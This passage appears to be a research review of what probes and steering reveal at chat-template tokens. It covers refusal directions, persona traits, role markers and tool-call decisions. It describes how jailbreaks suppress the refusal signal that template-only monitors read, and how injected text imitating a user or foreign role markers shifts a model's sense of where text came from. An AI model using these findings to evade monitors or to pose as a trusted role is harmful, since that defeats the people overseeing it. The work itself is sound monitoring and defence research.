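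Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families. They read the last two tokens before the reply, with visible reasoning switched off. To isolate the effect of a harmful word, they took 96 prompts and added to each one either a harm word or a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" or "garden". They used 24 such pairs. Subtracting the neutral state from the harmful one gives a shift, which they divided into four parts:

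shift = shared part + part due to the prompt + part due to the word + remainder.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the part of the shift shared across harm words made up 30% of its squared size just before the reply, while the part specific to the word made up only 15%. Different harm words therefore pushed the state in much the same direction there. At the harm word itself, 70% to 88% of the shift was specific to the word, and the shift barely predicted refusal (rank correlation about 0.2). Just before the reply, the correlation was 0.65 on prompts and words that the researchers had not used to find the direction. The template tokens were clearly more useful than the harm word for an overseer trying to predict what the model will do.

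Attention would again have been a poor guide, because the tokens before the reply did not attend more to a harm word than to its neutral partner. Direct attention to the word contributed 1% of the shift, and MLPs in the late layers contributed 73%. Because MLPs cannot move information between positions, attention must have carried some information about the word to these tokens. That information may have come through other tokens, or as a small signal that the MLPs amplified.

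The researchers also intervened at only these two positions while the model processed the prompt. Adding one and a half times the shared shift raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, and subtracting it lowered refusal in all eight. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points. This is more direct evidence than the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, because the intervention left every other prompt position alone. The small effect in some models suggests that they also rely on other routes to refusal, or that one direction captures only part of the decision.

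Zhang and colleagues also found that adding one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of prompts the models had answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 points. The state before the reply partly reflects the words in a request, so an overseer who treats it as a judgement of what the user wants will sometimes be wrong.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Researchers can use these errors to distinguish a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At each position, they located a cluster of refused harmful requests and a cluster of accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster the errors fell into.

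When the model had accepted a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request was closer to its states for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template it was closer to its states for other accepted requests. Similarly, when the model had refused a harmless request, its state was closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the request and to those for other refused requests at the end of the template. The state at the end of the request thus seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the state at the end of the template seems to reflect whether the model will refuse it.

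To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though steering along it makes models refuse ordinary requests. These different effects suggest that the two directions are distinct.

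The last token of a request is a flawed anchor because it varies between requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read a harm direction at this position in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained the readings. A probe might therefore respond to whether a request ends in a question mark or a full stop. The template's fixed tokens avoid this problem, although their states can still reflect the punctuation before them.

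Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used the participation ratio to measure how many directions the hidden states vary in at the template token where the refusal decision is visible. The ratio equals 10 if the states vary equally in ten directions and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. At this token it ranged from 8.6 to 14.7 in four models, compared with more than 33 at ordinary content tokens in the three models for which he reports both. Some of the difference is expected, because the template token is always the same while content tokens vary.

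A narrow state is easier to monitor, but comparisons between directions in it are less reliable. Two random directions in k dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√k in magnitude, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions but 0.26 for 15. Two unrelated probes at this token can therefore appear related by chance.

Even so, the refusal direction in OLMo 3 7B, an open research model, had a cosine of only 0.10 with the direction for approving or disapproving of an action. The cosine was 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B, but the Qwen figure is too close to the chance level to be convincing. At least in the first two models, predicting refusal is not the same as reading the model's moral judgement.

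Reblitz-Richardson then patched states between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo, restricting the patch to a growing number of directions related to morality. With 16 directions, the patch reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the refusal effect. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a fairly simple harm signal, though the sample is small and the estimate of the gap between refusal and judgement is uncertain. In layer 12 of Llama, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement.

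Llama's decision also became fixed earlier. In layer 16, patching in harmful content still increased refusal, but patching it out no longer had the consistent effect it had in earlier layers. An overseer could read the decision in layer 16, even though it would be too late to reverse it by changing the content there.

### When the model reasons first

In a reasoning model, the template tokens come before a long stretch of generated reasoning, and the decision to refuse or comply may still change during that reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this in four open models with 1,946 prompts, many near the border between harmful and harmless. They generated five pieces of reasoning for each prompt and five replies for each piece, and scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

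Suppose one piece of reasoning always leads to refusal and another always to compliance. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the prompt as a whole but 0 within each piece of reasoning. Holding the reasoning fixed substantially reduced the variation in all four models, so the reasoning affected the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003.

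The researchers examined the 32 prompts per model where the reasoning made the most difference. In a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and small differences in its wording could change the result. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

The researchers chose these prompts for their varied outcomes, so they are not typical. For other prompts, the models, especially Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, refused every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that this consistency doesn't show that the decision came before the reasoning, since separate pieces of reasoning can reach the same conclusion.

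Reblitz-Richardson's experiments also suggest that reasoning can change whether GPT-OSS refuses. Reasoning that stressed the harm in a request led the model to refuse all seven of the benign requests he tested, and other reasoning reversed some refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in the DeepSeek-trained Llama model, altering either the hidden states or the text of the reasoning left part of the refusal preserved in the other. The refusal direction was also less reliable in the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, and removing it typically lowered scores on benign reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

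A reading taken before the model reasons can therefore at best predict whether the model will refuse. The prediction may be quite accurate for requests that the model always refuses, but poor for borderline ones, where an overseer has the most to learn. The overseer would have to read the model's state again during the reasoning or after it ends.

### Traits and emotional tone

An overseer might also look just before the reply for signs of which tool the model is about to call or what traits its answer will show. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. The researchers used system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait, and found that the matching direction was more active before the reply when the model went on to show the trait. According to *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to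 edit out sycophancy*, a summary of the work, they compared each direction with the model's state after the last prompt token, and a closer match was associated with a stronger trait in the reply.

System prompts that ask for a trait make this an easy test. Most models follow an instruction to flatter the user, so a direction that only detected the instruction would also predict flattery. A more informative test would be to predict which of several replies will be sycophantic when they all have the same system prompt.

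The directions may also change with the persona the model adopts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* prompted models to adopt various personas, extracted the trait directions again, and found that the same trait was represented differently under different personas. A probe built on the default assistant may therefore work less well once the model has moved away from that role, which is when an overseer would most want to use it.

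There is some evidence that these tokens also carry information about the reply's emotional tone. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Hybrid Horizons' *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a commentary on that work, the colon after "Assistant" gives a better reading of the reply's emotional stance than the user's last token does. The commentary also describes the representations as local, tracking the emotion relevant to the current text and the next few tokens rather than a steady mood across the whole conversation. If so, a reading at the colon would be more useful for the start of a reply than for the whole of a long one.

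### The cost of relying on a few positions

Refusal that depends on a few known tokens takes little compute to monitor, but disturbing those tokens can defeat both the refusal and a monitor that reads only them. Leong and colleagues applied harmfulness probes to the template tokens of Llama 3 8B on prompts designed to bypass its safety training. The harm signal began low and rose sharply in the middle layers when an attack failed, but stayed weak at every template position when one succeeded. Arditi and colleagues observed something similar with one attack on a small Qwen model, where activation along the refusal direction at the last token was similar to that for a harmless request.

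One remedy is to read the end of the request as well. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On persuasion attacks against a Qwen2 model, it classified 75% of prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests. Because the last token can strongly affect such readings, the detector is worth testing on requests with different endings.

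Leong and colleagues applied harmfulness probes trained on the template region, without retraining, to the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. In Llama 3 8B, probes from the middle layers remained accurate throughout. The model therefore represents harm similarly when it reads a request and when it writes a reply, so an overseer can use the same probe for both.

They turned this into a defence that checks each token of the reply as the model generates it. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the hidden state, which prompts the model to refuse. They set the threshold between the average scores of harmful and harmless replies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

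| Model | Type of attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed, hand-written prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Machine-generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Repeated rewriting by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed, hand-written prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Machine-generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Repeated rewriting by another model | 56.6% | 16.2% |

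The defence works best against the fixed prompt and worst against the attack that adapts to each request. None of the attacks targeted the probe, and the table does not show how often the defence would interrupt a harmless reply. Leong and colleagues call it a proof of concept because the model still relies on the template.

Training can address that reliance more directly. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions at positions in both the prompt and the reply, so that recognising harm at any of them should lead to refusal. Its abstract reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Spreading the decision across positions need not make it harder to monitor, because an overseer can still read the information at the template tokens as long as it is reliably present there.

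## Role markers

A coming refusal is often readable at the assistant marker just before the reply, which is the last of many role markers in a conversation. Every message opens with one, which labels the text after it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Developers train models to give these sources different authority. For example, a model should normally carry out a request from the user, but treat the same sentence only as data if it appears on a web page fetched by a tool.

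The role marker comes at the start of a message, but its label applies to the whole message. If a tool returns a 3,000-token web page, the model has to treat the last token as tool output even though the marker is 3,000 tokens back. The token that closes the message does not help, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to it.

A model could keep track of a message's role by copying it into the hidden state of every token in the message. It could also leave the role at the marker and look it up through attention only when needed, or largely ignore the marker and infer the source from how the text reads. A probe should be able to read the role at ordinary words in the message if the model copies it there, but those words need not contain it if the model only looks it up.

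### One role, many token sequences

The table describes the formats of five model families, as the two main studies of role markers record them.

| Model family | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Start token, role name, newline | End token |
| Phi-4 | Start token, role name, separator token | End token |
| Llama 3 | Header-opening token, role name, header-closing token, blank line | End-of-turn token |
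| Gemma 3 | Turn-opening token, "user" or "model" | Turn-closing token |
| gpt-oss | Start token, role name, message token | End token |

Role markers differ in structure as well as spelling. Gemma 3 has no system or tool role, so its template turns a system message into a user turn and drops a tool message. Gemma 4 has a system role. In gpt-oss, the model's reasoning and its final answer are both labeled "assistant", and a further token and the word "analysis" or "final" distinguish them. An overseer therefore has to define a role by the whole opening sequence, and can't assume that every role has its own sequence.

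Like other special tokens, role markers mean nothing to a model until it is trained on them. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produces gibberish when its prompt uses the chat template. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that in the base model Nemotron-LD-8B, the starting vectors of the two tokens that open and close a message are exactly zero until chat training.

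### Probing for the role at ordinary words

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a linear probe to tell from a single token's hidden state which role's tags surrounded it. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in turn in the tags for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They kept the text constant because user messages in real conversations tend to be questions and reasoning tends to sound like analysis. A probe trained on those conversations could learn the style without using the tags, which would make it a poor test of whether the role spreads from the marker to the text inside the tags.

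The researchers left the tag tokens out of the training data, so the probe could succeed only if the tags had changed the hidden states of the words between them. In many models the final answer comes after a block of reasoning, so they also added random filler before the other roles to match their positions to the answer's.

The researchers accepted a probe only if it could classify neutral passages it had not seen in training and identify roles in real conversations, even though its training included no conversations. The neutral passages contain the same words under every tag, so a probe that classifies them correctly shows that the marker's influence has reached the body of the message.

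The second check gave a less expected result. Ye and colleagues took a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes and averaged the probe's probability for "reasoning" over the tokens of the model's actual reasoning. This reasoning score was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside a single user message. In that last case, the reasoning had a user score of only 2%, although its tags marked it as user text.

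The pattern held for other roles and models. In 200 conversations per model, the researchers compared user messages in their correct tags with the same messages in tool tags.

| Model | User score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, user tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
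| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

If the tags alone determined the scores, the user score inside tool tags would be near zero. Text in the assistant's style was even less sensitive to the tags, keeping an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style both feed into the same internal representation of role, and that style dominates when they conflict.

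The percentages may understate the tag's effect, because the probe turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the probe chooses between three roles, user-like wording adds 5 to the user score, and a tool tag adds 3 to the tool score. The user role then gets e^5 ÷ (e^5 + e^3 + 1), or about 88%, and the tool role gets 12%. Without the tag, the tool role would get less than 1%. The hidden state contains the tag's full contribution, but the wording outweighs it. In the table, the tool score rises in all four models when the tag changes. A low tool score therefore doesn't show that the tag's information is missing from the hidden state, and another probe might recover it.

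### What counts as style

Some of the cues are very small. Ye and colleagues wrote imitations of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and placed them in user messages. The imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's own reasoning. Replacing the phrase "The user", a common opening in this model's reasoning, lowered the imitations' score to 65%. Rewriting their clipped fragments as standard prose lowered it to 42%.

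In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning begins directly after a tag, so an initial "The" has no space before it and gets a different token from "The" after a space. Only the token without the space strongly raises the reasoning score by itself.

A plain statement about where text came from can also shift a model's hidden states. The researchers hid one fixed command in web pages, framed in 212 ways. Some framings said that the text came from the user, and others copied the role markers of a different model family. Framings that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Another family's markers are ordinary text in the tested model's template, yet they moved the hidden states in the same direction as real tags.

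Position is the main cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. The probe gave this prompt a system score of about 5%, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. The probe could not have learned this from its training data, because position was the same for every role there. The model probably learned it during its own training, where system prompts normally come first. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b.

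The readings correlate with the model's behaviour. In 160 prompts where the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 when predicting from the number of tokens. Attacks that imitated a more trusted role also succeeded more often when the probe gave that role a higher score. But these experiments changed the wording or framing and measured both the score and the outcome. New wording can affect a model in other ways, so the results don't show that the role direction itself drives behaviour. Steering along that direction might show this.

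### Moving the same sentence to another role

*The Self-Correction Illusion* tests the tag's effect on behaviour more directly. The researchers inserted a wrong step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems where the model carried on without correcting it. They then repeated the claim word for word as a user message, as a calculator's result, or in a system message between "memory" tags, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the baseline, they asked for the audit without repeating the claim. Qwen2.5-72B, also one of the models tested, judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

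They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The table gives the share of errors flagged in seven of those combinations.

| Model and task | No copy | User message | Tool result | System "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
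| Phi-4 14B, arithmetic | 20% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one role raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the largest gain in each was between 23 and 93 percentage points. The other two, one of which was gpt-oss-20B, already had high baselines.

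The repetition might have drawn attention to the error, since the baseline contains the claim once and the other conditions contain it twice. To check, the researchers put the second copy inside the reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B. The rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the second copy was in the system message.

The boundary around the claim explains some of the remaining difference. Square brackets with no role raised the rate to 33%, and a meaningless pair of tags raised it to 40%. The researchers credit the last 30 points, from 40% to 70%, to the system role. But in another control, when they kept the system role and replaced the word "memory" with the nonsense string "xqzy", the rate fell to 30%, no better than a boundary with no role. Much of the gain in Qwen's best condition therefore came from the ordinary word "memory" in the message.

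Llama's results are better evidence that the role marker itself has an effect. On arithmetic, Llama flagged 60% of errors in user messages but only 3% in tool results. On logic puzzles, it flagged 93% in user messages and 27% in tool results. Both conditions present the same claim as outside material, so the repetition and the boundary can't explain the difference. The tool message also carries the name "calculator", which could make a wrong sum seem more reliable, but that seems less relevant to the logic puzzles.

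The roles affected what the models said about the error more than whether they could solve the problem. Without a copy, Qwen and Llama already reached the right final answer in 77% and 70% of the arithmetic problems, usually by silently recalculating, and no role changed these rates significantly. In a separate test on problems that Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3% of the time when it came from outside. Adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory as true raised the second rate to 70%, so here too the text of a prompt can override the effect of a role.

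These results are compatible with the finding that style outweighs tags if the tag matters most when the wording gives little indication of the source. "5 × 16 = 96" could come from a user, a calculator or the model. The neutral web text on which Ye and colleagues trained their probes is similarly ambiguous. A long passage in the style of the model's reasoning gives many more cues about its source.

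The relabelling experiment shows that the input has an effect but not where the model stores the role. The researchers also trained a probe on Qwen's last layer to predict whether Qwen would flag an error, but its accuracy of 57% was no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They averaged the hidden states over the whole message and the audit request, which could easily hide a signal at a few tokens.

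### Features that chat training adds

If base models cannot use role markers, comparing a base model with its chat version should show what training adds at these tokens. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, made this comparison for Gemma 2 2B, using the middle layer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns one list of features, and each feature has a direction in the base model and another in the chat model. The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

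score = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) ÷ the larger of the two).

The score is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal, and 0.975 when the chat length is 1 and the base length is 0.05. Minder and colleagues classify anything scoring 0.9 or higher as "chat-only".

The number of chat-only features found depends heavily on how the crosscoder is trained. The standard method penalises long directions, which can shrink a feature's direction for the base model to zero even though the base model has the feature. This method produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, but a further test showed that at least two thirds were also present in the base model. A method that instead limits how many features can be active at once produced 134, of which one failed the same test.

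About 40% of those 134 features, or roughly 54, have more than half of their activations on template tokens. This is a high concentration, since a template adds only a few tokens to each message and half of the training text was web pages with no template. But template tokens include the start-of-text and end-of-turn tokens as well as role markers such as the one before the reply, so the figure doesn't show that 40% of the new features represent roles. Many of the interpretable chat-only features concern how to respond, for example to a harmful request, a false statement or a question about the model's own experiences.

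To test whether the states at template tokens affect the output, Minder and colleagues ran the upper half of the chat model on hidden states from the base model, restoring the chat model's own states only at the template tokens. They measured the difference from the normal chat model with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. The divergence was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens. They skipped the first token because the model predicts it directly from a template token, which would have made the match trivial.

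These figures are as good as, or slightly better than, those from adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features at every position. In the early part of the reply, adding those features closed 50% of the gap between the base states and the chat model. The template tokens alone thus account for around half of the difference there, and the rest must come from other positions. The experiment covers one small model at one layer. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from one the base model already used in other contexts.

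### Where to read the role

Role information is spread across the message. Probes detect the role tag's influence at ordinary words, and they detect a role there even when the tags are removed. Much of the processing that turns a base model into a chat model is concentrated at template tokens, but this processing is not a record of who wrote each sentence.

The role of a message doesn't seem to change everything the model represents about its content. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined how models keep track of the traits of several people in a conversation, and found that they represented traits the user or assistant claimed for themselves in mostly the same way as traits of a third person. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) placed the same text in assistant, user and system messages, and similarly described a separate "self-index" that marks a message as the model's own.

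A role probe is useful at the words of a message, where it can measure which role the model represents. The hidden state at the opening marker can't show how the model will interpret the message, because the message comes after it. An overseer can get the role the template assigned from the token IDs, far more reliably than from a probe. A mismatch between the assigned role and the represented one is a warning sign, such as a high user score for a sentence inside tool tags. Ye and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to detect injected instructions before the model replies, but leave this for future work.

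Averaging scores over a whole message would miss most injected commands. If a web page has 2,000 tokens and 40 of them form a command with a user score of 90%, while the rest score 5%, the average is below 7%. The overseer would need to score short passages separately. The start of a passage may also be misleading, because the imitations' reasoning scores began low and rose through the text. System scores fall with distance from the start whatever the tags are, so the overseer would need to compare them with scores for other text at the same position.

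Probing only the token that closes a message would take less compute, because it comes at a known point and can attend to the whole text. The role probes excluded all tag tokens, so they give no evidence on whether a mismatch is readable there. A single hidden state also might not reflect one suspicious sentence in a long page. For now, an overseer who wants to know which role the model attributes a passage to has to read the hidden states at the passage's own tokens.

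## Tool-call delimiters and the choice of a tool

The template supplies most role markers, but the model writes the token that opens a tool call. Since a call can send an email or issue a refund, an overseer would benefit from detecting the decision to call a tool before the call is executed.

A call involves three decisions, which fall at different points relative to the call-opening token.

| Decision | Where researchers read it | Where it appears in the output |
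|---|---|---|
| Whether the task needs a tool | Last prompt token | Nowhere directly |
| Whether to open a call | Last prompt token, or during reasoning | At the call-opening token |
| Which tool to name | Just before the tool's name | After the call-opening token |

The model predicts the call-opening token from the hidden state one position earlier. A probe for the decision to call a tool would be trivial at the call-opening token itself, because the token's presence already shows that the model is making a call.

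### Whether the task needs a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool. One set runs from 20 + 20 to arithmetic on numbers in the trillions, and another from the capital of France to facts about invented entities. Each model first tried every task without tools, and a task counted as needing a tool if that model failed.

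The researchers then trained a linear probe on 900 tasks, using the last prompt token's hidden states from all layers. On 2,250 other tasks, it predicted the need for a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six Qwen3 and Llama models. Probes on the middle or last layer alone reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

The probe was a better guide to whether a task needed a tool than the model's own inclination to call one. The researchers began Qwen3-4B-Instruct's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and they tested different signals for choosing between the two. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% when the choice was based on the probe and 85.6% when it was based on the probability of the call-opening token. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the method lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 69.7% at a middle threshold.

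The claim that models "already know" goes further than the probe results. Because the researchers supplied the labels, a probe could learn that long numbers predict failure even if the model represents only the numbers' length. The AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out surface cues to difficulty. When they applied the probe to six sets of existing questions without retraining it, its AUROC fell to 0.67–0.80.

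*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a similar probe, built on sparse-autoencoder features, that reads the model's state before each action. In GPT-OSS, it found 74% of the steps that required a tool and raised a false alarm on 23% of the others. In Gemma, the figures were 75% and 32%. An overseer using this probe to catch missing calls would overlook about a quarter of them.

### The gap between knowing and doing

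A model can carry information about its need for a tool and still not call one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran four models ten times on each question without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then gave the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The table gives errors as a share of all questions.

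| Model | Arithmetic, unneeded call | Arithmetic, missing call | TruthfulQA, unneeded call | TruthfulQA, missing call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

The decision to call a tool didn't match the need for one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual ones. Qwen3-8B calls tools too often on arithmetic and too rarely on TruthfulQA, so a general bias for or against tools can't explain the errors.

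The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both worked at least moderately well on arithmetic in most models, but need was harder to predict on TruthfulQA, where it is hard to judge a question's difficulty from its wording. In some models, the two probe directions partly aligned in the middle layers. At the last token in the late layers, they were nearly orthogonal, so moving the state along one would barely change the other probe's score.

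Some of this separation follows from the model's behaviour, because whether it needs a tool is only weakly related to whether it calls one. The correlation works out to about 0.22 in Qwen3-8B's arithmetic results. But it is the same whichever layer the probes read, so it can't explain why the alignment drops in the late layers.

Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions and found that when the need probe and the model's action disagreed, the probe was usually right. They conclude that models usually recognise the need but fail to act on it. This assumes that the probe's output reflects what the model believes. The researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, so it would tend to be right more often than the model's action even if the model never used the information. Research on refusal offers a suggestive parallel, since models can represent a request as harmful and still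 comply, but in that work researchers also steered the harmfulness and refusal directions separately.

The information is useful whether or not it amounts to a belief. The researchers forced the call-opening token when the need probe predicted that a tool was necessary, and blocked it otherwise. On new arithmetic questions, this cut mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, mismatches fell from 30.5% to 19.9% in Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% in Llama. Behaviour can therefore be controlled well at the call-opening token, even though the probe reads the information from an earlier position.

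### Whether to open a call

An agent's prompt combines instructions, tool descriptions, format rules and a request, so it is hard to know which part to vary in an experiment. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that in coding tasks, changing a single verb can determine whether the model calls a tool. Qwen3-8B opens a call to a file-writing tool when the user asks it to "write" a function, but replies in text when asked to "discuss" the same function.

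The researchers switched off visible reasoning, so that the first token of the reply showed whether the model had opened a tool call. They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb changed the outcome, using 300 to develop their measures and 200 to test them.

They began with activation patching, copying the hidden state at one layer and position from each action prompt into its matching discussion prompt. In the early layers, the patch had its effect at the verb. In later layers the effect moved to the last prompt token, and at layer 24 of 36 the patch produced a call for every test pair. They then averaged the differences at that layer and position:

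tool-call vector = average of (state for action prompt − state for discussion prompt).

Adding this vector to the discussion prompts raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the action prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. The model's raw score for the call-opening token averaged 32.28 on action prompts and 25.11 on discussion prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the discussion-prompt score by 7.39, or 103% of the gap. In a separate test, a random vector of the same length produced calls on 19% of discussion prompts, so a small part of the effect may come from disturbing the model's state in any direction.

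### What suppression means

Gong and colleagues describe the tool-call vector as "shaped by suppression", meaning that the prompt creates a strong tendency to call a tool and some requests reduce it. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with neutral verbs such as "handle" and 0.004 with discussion verbs. The tendency comes mainly from the format rules, which include the call-opening token. The probability fell almost to zero for both kinds of request when the researchers removed these rules, and it was close to 1 for both when they kept only these rules.

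Transcoders, which approximate the output of an MLP as a sum of many features, can be used to trace how a discussion verb lowers the probability of a tool call. In layers 20 to 23, features more active on discussion prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on action prompts. Most of the strongest discussion features pushed the state away from calling a tool. Switching off five of them raised the call rate on unchanged discussion prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off randomly chosen features gave a rate of 2.5%.

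Suppression is therefore the larger part of the mechanism, but action verbs also raised the call rate, from 87% with neutral verbs to 100%. A verb's effect depends on the available tool. "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases when the only tool wrote files, but in every case when the tool submitted reviews.

Later layers turn the resulting state into a token. One feature in the MLP of layer 34 responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions and pushes the model toward producing the call-opening token. Setting only this feature on discussion prompts to its value in the matching action prompts made the model open a call in 37.0% of cases. The rate was 6.5% for a control feature and 41.0% when the whole MLP output was patched. The feature therefore accounts for most of that MLP's contribution, but other components must also matter, since adding the vector at layer 24 produces a call every time.

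The perfect scores come from prompts selected because one word flipped the outcome. In longer agent sessions, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context, adding the same vector in Qwen3-8B turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, but subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of calls. Random vectors changed at most 1.5%, so the vector evidently affects real decisions. In six other models, patching the full state at a chosen layer restored 93.5% to 100% of calls on the selected prompts.

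### Changing the call rate without changing the tool

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decision to call a tool is separate from the choice of tool. They ranked requests by the probability that the reply would begin with the call-opening token, then subtracted the average last-token state of the low-ranked requests from that of the high-ranked requests.

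In Qwen3-4B, adding twice this direction at every position raised the tool-call rate from 7% to 82%. The model still chose suitable tools. It used search for all its calls on factual questions, the calculator for 99% of calls on arithmetic, and Python for 90% of calls on string and date tasks. Subtracting the direction at the same strength stopped tool calls in all five models tested. At high strengths, some models wrote malformed calls or named tools that did not exist.

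Chen and colleagues used the first-token probability to rank requests, but they generated full replies to measure call rates because some calls open in the middle of a reply. An overseer who reads only the last prompt token could therefore miss a call that isn't determined until later in the reply.

### When reasoning comes before the call

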